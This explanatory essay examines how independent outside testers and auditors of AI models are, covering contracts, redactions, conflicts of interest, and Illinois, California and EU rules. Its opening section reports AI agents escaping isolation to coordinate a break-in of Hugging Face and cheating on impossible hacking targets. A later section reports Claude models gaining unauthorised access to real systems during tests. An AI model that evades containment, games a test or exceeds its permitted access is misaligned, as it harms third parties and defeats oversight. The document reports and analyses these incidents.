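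### Investigating an attack by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI then let three outsiders examine what had happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

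Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra worked for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, from the nonprofit Redwood Research, was under contract to METR. They took no payment but used about $400,000 in free credits. They had expected to spend two days at OpenAI. After they reported gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all, and gave them more records. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers.

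OpenAI set the period the outside testers could investigate, June 26 to July 13, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. OpenAI asked for one of them, whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The answer was largely yes, which makes the models look better. The test's creators estimated that 30–40% of the target programs were impossible to break into in the intended way, which led agents to look for ways to cheat. The finding looks well supported, but a developer that suggests a question can steer readers towards the explanation it prefers.

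The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its planned repairs, the agents' later break-in to the company's own systems and how the behaviour had arisen in training. METR had just called for much broader investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder, it wanted independent researchers to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the planned repairs would address the cause. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

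OpenAI agreed at the start that the team could describe the scope and terms of its work in a general way, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. The report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. The team's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version. The team paraphrased some of the others and marked each paraphrase.

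METR also revised the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after comments from OpenAI. In a footnote, it said it worried that the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after another serious incident, and that this worry had affected judgement calls in the writing and editing. METR had no fee to lose, but it risked not being invited back. It stood by its substantive conclusions.

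The free credits created a different problem. The team relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read around 1,300 records of agents' work, most of them extremely long, and about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of that same model. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis but couldn't rule them out. They also found that it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Another company's model would have provided a check, but OpenAI might not have let its confidential records go to a competitor.

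### Publishing without the developer's approval

METR negotiated more freedom for a pilot project with several developers in early 2026. It sent the companies a draft of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* a week before publication to notify them, not to ask for their approval. But it had also let them redact non-public information and withdraw without an announcement.

A right to withdraw silently can make the published results misleading as a whole, even if every word is true. Suppose ten companies take part, four receive bad assessments and two of them withdraw. Readers see two bad assessments out of eight, or 25%, when the real share was 40%. METR could fix this by publishing the number of companies that started.

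In October 2026, Anthropic gave METR broader access and publication rights. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. The METR employees can publish their assessments without prior approval, but Anthropic can make limited redactions of material such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of how its models are built.

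A separate METR report, published in November, shows how much even a tester with broad access may have to leave out. After studying about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR thought Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration. METR was able to publish this criticism just before Anthropic's planned share sale, but Anthropic's redactions kept it from giving more detailed estimates.

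Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that Anthropic's redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. He said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help competitors speed up too. He may be right, but outsiders can't judge that without knowing what Anthropic removed. A tester's right to publish its conclusions is much less useful if it can't also publish enough evidence for others to test them.

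### A fee is not a shareholding

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, thinks testers should charge for their work. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo generally asks for a market-rate fee but refuses work if the pay depends on the outcome. Apollo doesn't take investments or miscellaneous grants from organisations it tests or expects to test. Staff with a financial interest in a developer can't work on that developer's evaluation.

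These rules make sense because fees and shareholdings create different incentives. A tester that charges a hypothetical $200,000 gets the same amount whether the model passes or fails, but one with $10 million in the developer's shares loses $500,000 if a bad report cuts their value by 5%. The paid tester may still soften its report to win the next contract, but it can reduce that temptation by finding other clients, whereas a shareholder can remove its conflict only by selling its shares.

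Developers could also pay testers through a common fund. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes an AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum would bring together its founding members and provide the initial funding. Like Gujarat's central pool, the fund would end direct payment by the developer, but testers would still have a reason to please any developer that could pick them again.

### FrontierMath's undisclosed funder

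Even a small financial tie can do damage when a contract keeps it secret. In November 2024, the research institute Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems for testing AI models, without mentioning that OpenAI had funded it. Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support only in December, around the time OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored about 25%, compared with about 2% for earlier models.

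Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing it until around o3's launch. He admitted Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and had promised only verbally not to train its models on them.

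There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke this promise. The public version of o3 scored only about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025, but this lower score doesn't show that anyone cheated, because OpenAI had released a different version from the one it announced, and both the computing power and the set of problems had changed. The problem is that OpenAI published an impressive result on a test it had paid for and could read, when almost nobody outside knew either fact.

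Epoch has since explained what OpenAI owns and can see, and it withholds from OpenAI the solutions to about 50 problems. If a model did much worse on those problems than on similar ones whose solutions OpenAI had, this would suggest that the available solutions had leaked into its training. But a modest advantage would be hard to detect with only 50 problems. For a model that can solve 25% of such problems, the score on a random set of 50 will vary by about 12 percentage points either way (1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.12).

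### Who takes the blame when a test goes wrong?

A cybersecurity test can harm people outside it if the model can reach the internet. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during such tests. SecurityWeek reports that the company found three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed a separate batch containing a fourth incident, from January, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic came across that batch in August while gathering material for METR's investigation.

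When a model breaks into a stranger's computer during a test like this, whoever set up the test and the model's developer have reason to blame each other, and both the set-up and the model may be at fault. An outside firm running the test may also fear losing business from the developer and the developer's competitors if it admits a mistake. The developer may not want to publicise the mistake either, because the same incident shows its model behaving badly.

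A contract can make these incidents harder to hide. It could name the person responsible for checking the network before the test, require both sides to keep the full logs, and set a deadline for telling anyone whose system the model entered. It should also let an outsider read the logs if the two sides disagree about the cause. The fourth Claude incident became known about seven months after it happened, and only because Anthropic was preparing records for someone else.

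### What voluntary standards ask for

AEF-1, the evaluation standard that requires testers to disclose their ties, addresses one part of this problem. Other proposals deal with access and publication.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes how its members arrange outside assessments "where appropriate". It says these assessments can confirm safety claims, add independent methods and supplement a developer's expertise. This is a useful account of industry practice, but a company that thinks an outside test is inappropriate can skip it and still follow the guidance.

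The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute promotes a more demanding approach in which auditors use deep, secure access to non-public information to verify developers' safety and security claims. Its four AI Assurance Levels range from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of a system, to AAL-4, continuous checking designed to work even against deception. The institute recommends that the lead auditor hold no direct equity in the company being audited. This rule would have prevented Amazon from serving as Anthropic's lead auditor, but not from testing the model and reporting a flaw.

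*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends that evaluators be as transparent as possible. Readers should be able to judge an evaluation's quality and limits, and other evaluators should be able to repeat it, or at least reuse its methods, where feasible. Amazon's test of Fable 5 falls well short of this standard, even allowing for the good reasons to keep some prompts secret.

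These standards are voluntary, so the developers and testers with the most to hide are the least likely to follow them. Customers could put pressure on them by refusing to rely on tests that don't meet the standards. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of the testing nonprofit Humane Intelligence, criticised the standard practice in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". A business customer could begin by asking who wrote the test, who graded it and who approved the report.

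### Testing without a contract

A tester can avoid the developer's terms on publication by not signing them. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations since March 2023, and METR worked with the developer on 12 of them. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese developers that let people download their models. Anyone with suitable computers can test a downloaded model, and the developer can't cut off access.

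To test a model that runs only on the developer's or a cloud host's computers, an outside tester needs an account and has to accept terms of service that often forbid attempts to get past safeguards. A researcher at a small university may give up if threatened with a lawsuit, even a weak one.

In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections for researchers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts from suspension. To avoid favouring friendly researchers, the developer could let universities or other independent bodies approve applicants, or give suspended researchers a fair appeal.

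One objection to a safe harbour is that criminals would pose as researchers. A developer could respond by registering researchers in advance and keeping their logs, so that it could investigate anyone who misused a finding. A safe harbour also wouldn't bind a prosecutor or a third party whose system the tester damaged, and it wouldn't give the researcher early versions, raw reasoning or a model without safeguards. It gives testers more freedom to publish than a contract does, but usually much less access.

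Competitors are a harder case because the same tests can serve both safety and product development, as in Anthropic's dispute with OpenAI over access to Claude. A safe harbour that excluded every competitor would lose some of the most capable testers, but one that admitted them unconditionally could protect ordinary copying. A reasonable compromise would be to admit competitors that disclose their ties, report flaws to the developer and publish their main figures by a fixed date, including results that favour the developer.

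### A disclosure statement for Amazon's test

Disclosing a conflict of interest can make an adviser exaggerate more, as the coin-jar experiments found, so a disclosure statement should also include facts that others can check. The statement below does this for Amazon's test of Fable 5, using public accounts from Amazon, Anthropic, the press and Katie Moussouris. Blank cells mark what is unknown or disputed, and Amazon could fill in most of them without revealing any prompts.

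| Item | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Tester | Researchers at Amazon |
| Model tested | Claude Fable 5, with its original June 2026 safeguards |
| Who asked for the test | |
| Investment in the developer | At least $13 billion by June 2026 |
| Other business with the developer | Amazon sells Claude through Bedrock. Anthropic has committed to spend over $100 billion on AWS technology in ten years. |
| Competing products | Amazon's Nova models |
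| Payment for the test, and whether it depended on the result | |
| Testers' personal shareholdings in Anthropic or Amazon | |
| Start date and hours spent | |
| Special access beyond an ordinary customer's | |
| Who chose the targets | |
| Material tested | Open-source code with known vulnerabilities, and new code with planted flaws |
| Number of attempts and success rate | |
| Rule for counting a success | |
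| Main finding | Fable 5 identified vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. |
| When Amazon told Anthropic | |
| When Amazon told the government | June 11, 2026 |
| Who could change or block publication | |
| Who has the full report | Amazon, Anthropic, the US government and at least one outside expert |
| Planned publication date | |
| Tester's part in the repair | Amazon worked with Anthropic on the new safeguards, then publicly endorsed them. |

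## Laws and pledges that require independent auditors

Voluntary standards cannot compel Amazon to supply the information missing from that table. In 2026, Illinois and California wrote auditors' independence into law. Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year, and California has set rules for anyone who does this kind of work. A European code of practice also calls for independent outsiders and, unlike the two state laws, expects them to test the model itself.

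### The Illinois audit

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies the requirement to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million the year before. The annual audits start on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

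Under the Act, a developer may not hire an auditor if either one "has a financial interest in the other party". Shares clearly count, so Amazon can't audit Anthropic and Microsoft can't audit OpenAI. But the Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it's less clear whether other ties count. Suppose Amazon sold all its Anthropic shares but kept selling Claude through Bedrock. It would still lose money if customers abandoned Claude, but its lawyers could argue that the legislature meant only ownership.

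The rule also covers only the developer and the auditor. The Act defines "affiliate" and counts affiliates' revenue to determine which developers are large, but the sentence on auditors doesn't mention them. An Amazon subsidiary with no Anthropic shares of its own could therefore claim to comply. A court might well reject that argument, but the legislature could have ruled it out by including affiliates in that sentence.

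Independence requirements leave a bigger gap for auditors tied to a developer's rivals. Meta's 49% stake in Scale AI would prevent Scale from auditing Meta but not Google, even though Meta would gain from a bad report on Google's models.

Individual auditors face a looser rule than their firms. The audit report must name everyone who worked on it and disclose any conflicts of interest, but the Act doesn't bar anyone with a conflict from the work. It also sets no waiting period for someone who has just left the developer.

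The developer chooses and pays the auditor. It can't make the fee depend on the result, but it may keep the same auditor indefinitely. Even Gujarat's old audit system limited auditors to three years in a row at the same plant.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why. The state is also entitled to a redacted copy, but nothing in the audit provisions requires the developer to hand over an unredacted one. The drafters evidently expected officials to see some unredacted reports, because another clause exempts those in the state's possession from public-records requests.

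Only the state's attorney general can sue to enforce the Act. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's sales brought in $1 million about every 16 minutes. A published report of serious violations would probably cost a developer much more than the fine. The penalties apply only to developers, so an auditor that conceals a tie faces no fine under the Act.

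From January 1, 2027, the Act requires a privately held developer to tell the state who owns at least 5% of it, and who did in the previous five years. For a publicly traded company, the threshold is 50%. Amazon would be on Anthropic's list while Anthropic is private, but could drop off it after the share sale. Investors could still find the holding in stock-market filings.

### California's two laws

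California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills on AI auditing on September 9, 2026, but neither requires developers to be audited. The state's existing law on advanced AI, like New York's, only requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The law firm Latham & Watkins calls this "a self-described policy commitment rather than an affirmative audit mandate".

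The first of the new laws, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. The law defines a covered audit as one that examines the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026).

AB 1405's test of independence is much broader than Illinois's. An auditor must turn down the work if any "financial, business, employment, or other interest or relationship" could reasonably be expected to make the auditor less independent or objective. Reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count by itself. Amazon and Microsoft would almost certainly fail this test even if they held no shares, because of their cloud contracts. A firm part-owned by a competitor would probably fail too, since the interest need not be in the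 developer. But a firm like Scale could reply that its owner's shares carry no votes and that directors step aside when necessary. The agency would then have to decide what a reasonable person would expect.

The same test could apply to Zico Kolter, who co-founded Gray Swan and is a director of OpenAI. If Gray Swan audited OpenAI under the Illinois law, its report would have to disclose Kolter's conflict only if he worked on the audit. A shared director does not clearly count as a financial interest between the companies. In California, Gray Swan would have to consider whether the relationship made it unfit to do the audit.

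AB 1405 also bans auditors from evaluating their own work, with no expiry date. This would probably disqualify Amazon from auditing the safeguards it helped Anthropic repair after June 2026.

The waiting period applies to individuals. A firm can't assign someone to an audit if that person worked for the developer in the previous 12 months and had material responsibility for whatever the firm is auditing. An earlier version of the bill would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the developer for 12 months after the audit. The final law forbids them to seek or accept one only while they are working on the audit, so they can start negotiating with the developer as soon as that work ends.

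Licensed accountants can instead follow their own profession's independence rules, which are older and more detailed than any written for AI. But accountants developed these rules for work such as checking financial statements, and a firm that follows them may still know very little about how language models fail.

The auditor gives its report to the developer, and AB 1405 doesn't require either of them to publish it. The report must describe what the auditor didn't assess and any important gaps in its access. The public registry will list details including each auditor's name, certifications and methods, but auditors don't have to name their owners, so a customer who checks the registry might not learn that a rival developer owns half of an auditing firm.

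Anyone can report misconduct by a registered auditor in California. The agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. These penalties apply to the auditor, whereas Illinois fines the developer. If the auditor is a licensed accountant, the California Board of Accountancy investigates.

The California Chamber of Commerce and TechCA, an industry group, opposed an earlier version of AB 1405. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, they argued that the bill mandated audits before there were comprehensive standards or enough qualified auditors. The enacted law doesn't mandate audits, and the registry doesn't open until 2029. But qualified auditors are scarce, and every tie that a law bars reduces the number who are eligible.

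### A designation that Amazon might obtain

California's other new law, SB 813, lets auditors apply to be designated "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The Government Operations Agency must develop criteria for the designation by January 1, 2028. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lists what the agency must consider.

An applicant should have "no operational or management dependence on the party being assessed or its affiliates". That party should also have no control over how the applicant reaches its conclusions. The applicant may charge market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result.

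These conditions address the problem seen in Gujarat, where a weak auditor needed the goodwill of the company it audited. Amazon's relationship with Anthropic is closer to the reverse, because Anthropic depends on Amazon for computing power and sales. Microsoft is harder to classify because its Copilot products run partly on OpenAI's models, which an official could reasonably call operational dependence.

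SB 813 has a separate criterion for conflicts of interest, which covers "identifying and managing" them and keeping financial relationships from affecting the organisation's judgement, but it sets no limit on shareholdings. The agency could adopt stricter criteria, and it must have procedures for suspending an organisation whose conflicts impair its independence. Every year, an organisation must also report to the agency and the legislature any changes in its funding that are relevant to its independence.

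From 2029, AB 1405 will close part of this gap by requiring organisations that conduct compliance audits to register and obey the stricter rule. But it doesn't cover red-teaming unrelated to compliance. Unless the agency's criteria prevent it, a large shareholder could red-team its partner's model, find little, and publish the result under a state-approved title that includes the word "independent".

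Developers will also have a say in the criteria, because the agency must convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as AI safety experts. The engineers know how to test a model, and competitors might catch each other's attempts to weaken a rule. But the companies share an interest in criteria that their favoured testers can meet.

An earlier draft of the law, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have made a favourable audit especially valuable to developers. In lawsuits over injuries or property damage, courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. The legislature removed that provision. Under the final law, an audit that follows the state's standards is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case.

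Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that California's laws were a first step in building the infrastructure for future audit mandates.

### An audit of compliance is not an attack on the model

Amazon's June 2026 test of Fable 5 would have been lawful under all these rules. Amazon was trying to break the model's safeguards, whereas the Illinois auditor checks whether a developer has followed the Act. The Act's requirements include publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks and keeping to it. If a developer commits in its plan to two weeks of red-teaming before each release, the auditor can check the dates, staff and records without having to attempt any jailbreaks.

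A developer can therefore pass the audit with a model that is easy to break, or fail it with a very secure model because it didn't publish a required document.

The independence rule doesn't extend to the testers whose work the auditor examines. A developer's plan must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but Illinois doesn't require those third parties to be free of financial interests. Anthropic could rely on Amazon's red team for much of its evidence, and an independent auditor could then truthfully confirm that Anthropic had carried out its plan. Developers must disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in their risk assessments, but not who owns those evaluators.

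The Act also would not have covered Microsoft's praise for GPT-5, because its ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies only to what a developer says about its own models. An investor that exaggerates the safety of its partner's model could be liable only under another law.

One reason to separate auditing from red-teaming is that an auditor needs to read documents, interview staff and be equally independent of every company, while a red team benefits from persistence and inside knowledge. Another is that barring everyone with a conflict of interest from attacking a model would have prevented Amazon from finding the flaw in Fable 5. A better rule would let anyone attack a model but stop developers from presenting a clean result from a tester with a conflict of interest as independent evidence.

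The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to covering red-teaming. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as voluntary guidance to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Besides running their own tests, companies that sign it promise to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models, as quoted in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*.

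According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the evaluators need suitable expertise and must follow strict security rules, and the developer must give them adequate access in return. This can include access to the model's written reasoning, the numbers it computes internally and the version with the fewest safeguards. A red team would want all of this access, even though an Illinois auditor might never need any of it.

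A company can skip outside evaluation if it has already shown that a model is comparably safe, or if it can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The second exemption makes independence harder to enforce. If a developer rejects Amazon and every firm with a rival among its owners, it may find nobody suitable and can then release the model with no outside test. The European think tank interface wanted to allow this exemption only after a four-week search. It also wanted the EU's AI Office, which oversees developers' compliance, to accredit evaluators. Developers would then have had a list to choose from.

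The public sees summaries of the developer's risk assessment and safeguards. The developer writes these summaries, so a reader may not learn how strongly an evaluator worded a criticism.

The table applies the four texts to three possible testers. For the American laws, it assumes the tester wants to conduct a compliance audit or, under SB 813, to be designated by the state to assess the developer. The European answers are based on the ordinary meaning of "independent", which would rule out a major shareholder more readily than a company tied only to a competitor.

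| | Amazon, for Anthropic | Microsoft, for OpenAI | A firm part-owned by the developer's rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | No. It owns shares in Anthropic. | No. It owns shares in OpenAI. | Yes, if the firm and the developer have no financial interest in each other. The text is silent on rivals. |
| California AB 1405 | Almost certainly not, because of its shares, its contracts and its work on the safeguards. | Almost certainly not, because of its shares and contracts. | Probably not. The text is silent on rivals, but its general test is broad enough to include them. |
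| California SB 813 | Possibly, if it can manage its conflicts. The text is silent on shareholdings. | Possibly, but its products depend partly on OpenAI's models. | Possibly, if it can manage its conflicts. The text is silent on rivals. |
| EU code of practice | Doubtful | Doubtful | Possibly |

### Voluntary pledges

The White House accord of September 29, 2026, on outside auditors is voluntary, so a company that breaks it doesn't face a fine like those Illinois can impose. What the promise requires also depends on what "outside" means. If it only means a different company, Amazon could audit Anthropic despite being its investor and cloud host.

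The accord is unlikely to replace the Illinois audit. Illinois lets developers comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, but only if the state has designated it as substantially equivalent or stricter. The document must also require independent audits, which a voluntary accord can't do.

Anthropic and OpenAI have each promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to its staff's. Under its October agreement with METR, Anthropic can redact limited material but can't block publication.

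METR has no shares in Anthropic and refuses its money, so it should easily pass the Illinois test. The greater risk is that people who share an office for months become friends or end up working for the same employer. AB 1405's ban on job-seeking during an audit would help, but it wouldn't apply even in 2029, because METR is assessing risk, not compliance with state law. Anthropic and METR could put the same ban in their contract.

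The value of OpenAI's promise depends mostly on whether embedded evaluators can publish what they find. If they were bound by the approval terms that OpenAI released in 2025, they would know far more than earlier testers did but would be no freer to disclose it.

### Government testers

A government institute can avoid the problem of shareholdings. Neither CAISI nor Britain's AI Security Institute has a stake in Anthropic, sells Claude or makes a rival model, so both would pass the Illinois test. But that test covers only financial interests, and a government tester's conflicts are more likely to be political.

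CAISI's researchers may have worked without interference during the Fable 5 dispute, but an employee who thought the Commerce Department's order unnecessary would have had to contradict the head of their own department. No share price or contract would have shown outsiders that pressure.

Government testers also rely on developers for access. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early versions of their models for CAISI to test, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary system for such tests. NDTV's *Trump Signs Order Giving Government Access To AI Models Before Release* reports that companies can provide access for up to 30 days before a planned launch.

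Companies have used these arrangements. Forlini (2026) reports that the government worked closely with OpenAI before the company released GPT-5.6 in July, and that Google gave officials early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber, a cybersecurity model.

However, "voluntary" may not be quite the right word. A developer can refuse METR at little risk, but refusing CAISI, whose parent department controls exports, is riskier, particularly after what happened to Fable 5. This gives CAISI an advantage that private testers lack. It also gives developers a reason to flatter CAISI in public, so a developer's account of how well the work went deserves some caution.

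According to Anthropic, government and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5 before its launch, yet Amazon found a bypass within days of the release. The earlier testers may have missed it, which would show that testers who own no shares in a developer can still overlook flaws. Or they may have found something similar and considered it harmless, in which case the government overruled its own testers. Anthropic doesn't give enough detail to tell which happened.

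A government may withhold its rules for testing as well as the results. The executive order required officials to complete a framework for the voluntary reviews by August 1. On the day the White House briefed AI companies, Semafor reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen the details. The White House wouldn't comment on whether it would publish the framework, so companies without an invitation might have had to decide whether to join without reading it.

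Parts of such a framework may need to stay secret for the same reason some test prompts do. But the secrecy also kept outsiders from learning what counted as a failure, or whether officials had to disclose one. The withheld NIST study is a reason not to assume they will.

Staff who move between governments and developers create another tie between the two. Paul Christiano went from advising CAISI to a seat on OpenAI's boards. Governments need people with his expertise but usually can't match what AI companies pay. A waiting period before joining a developer would reduce the temptation to please a future employer, but it might also discourage good researchers from joining the government.

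Britain's institute is a partial check on CAISI because it doesn't answer to the US Commerce Department. If both institutes examine the same model, an American official can't suppress a bad result just by silencing CAISI. But the British institute still needs the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model. Its result for GPT-5.5 appeared in a system card that OpenAI wrote, though the card included the number of attempts and the limits of the test.
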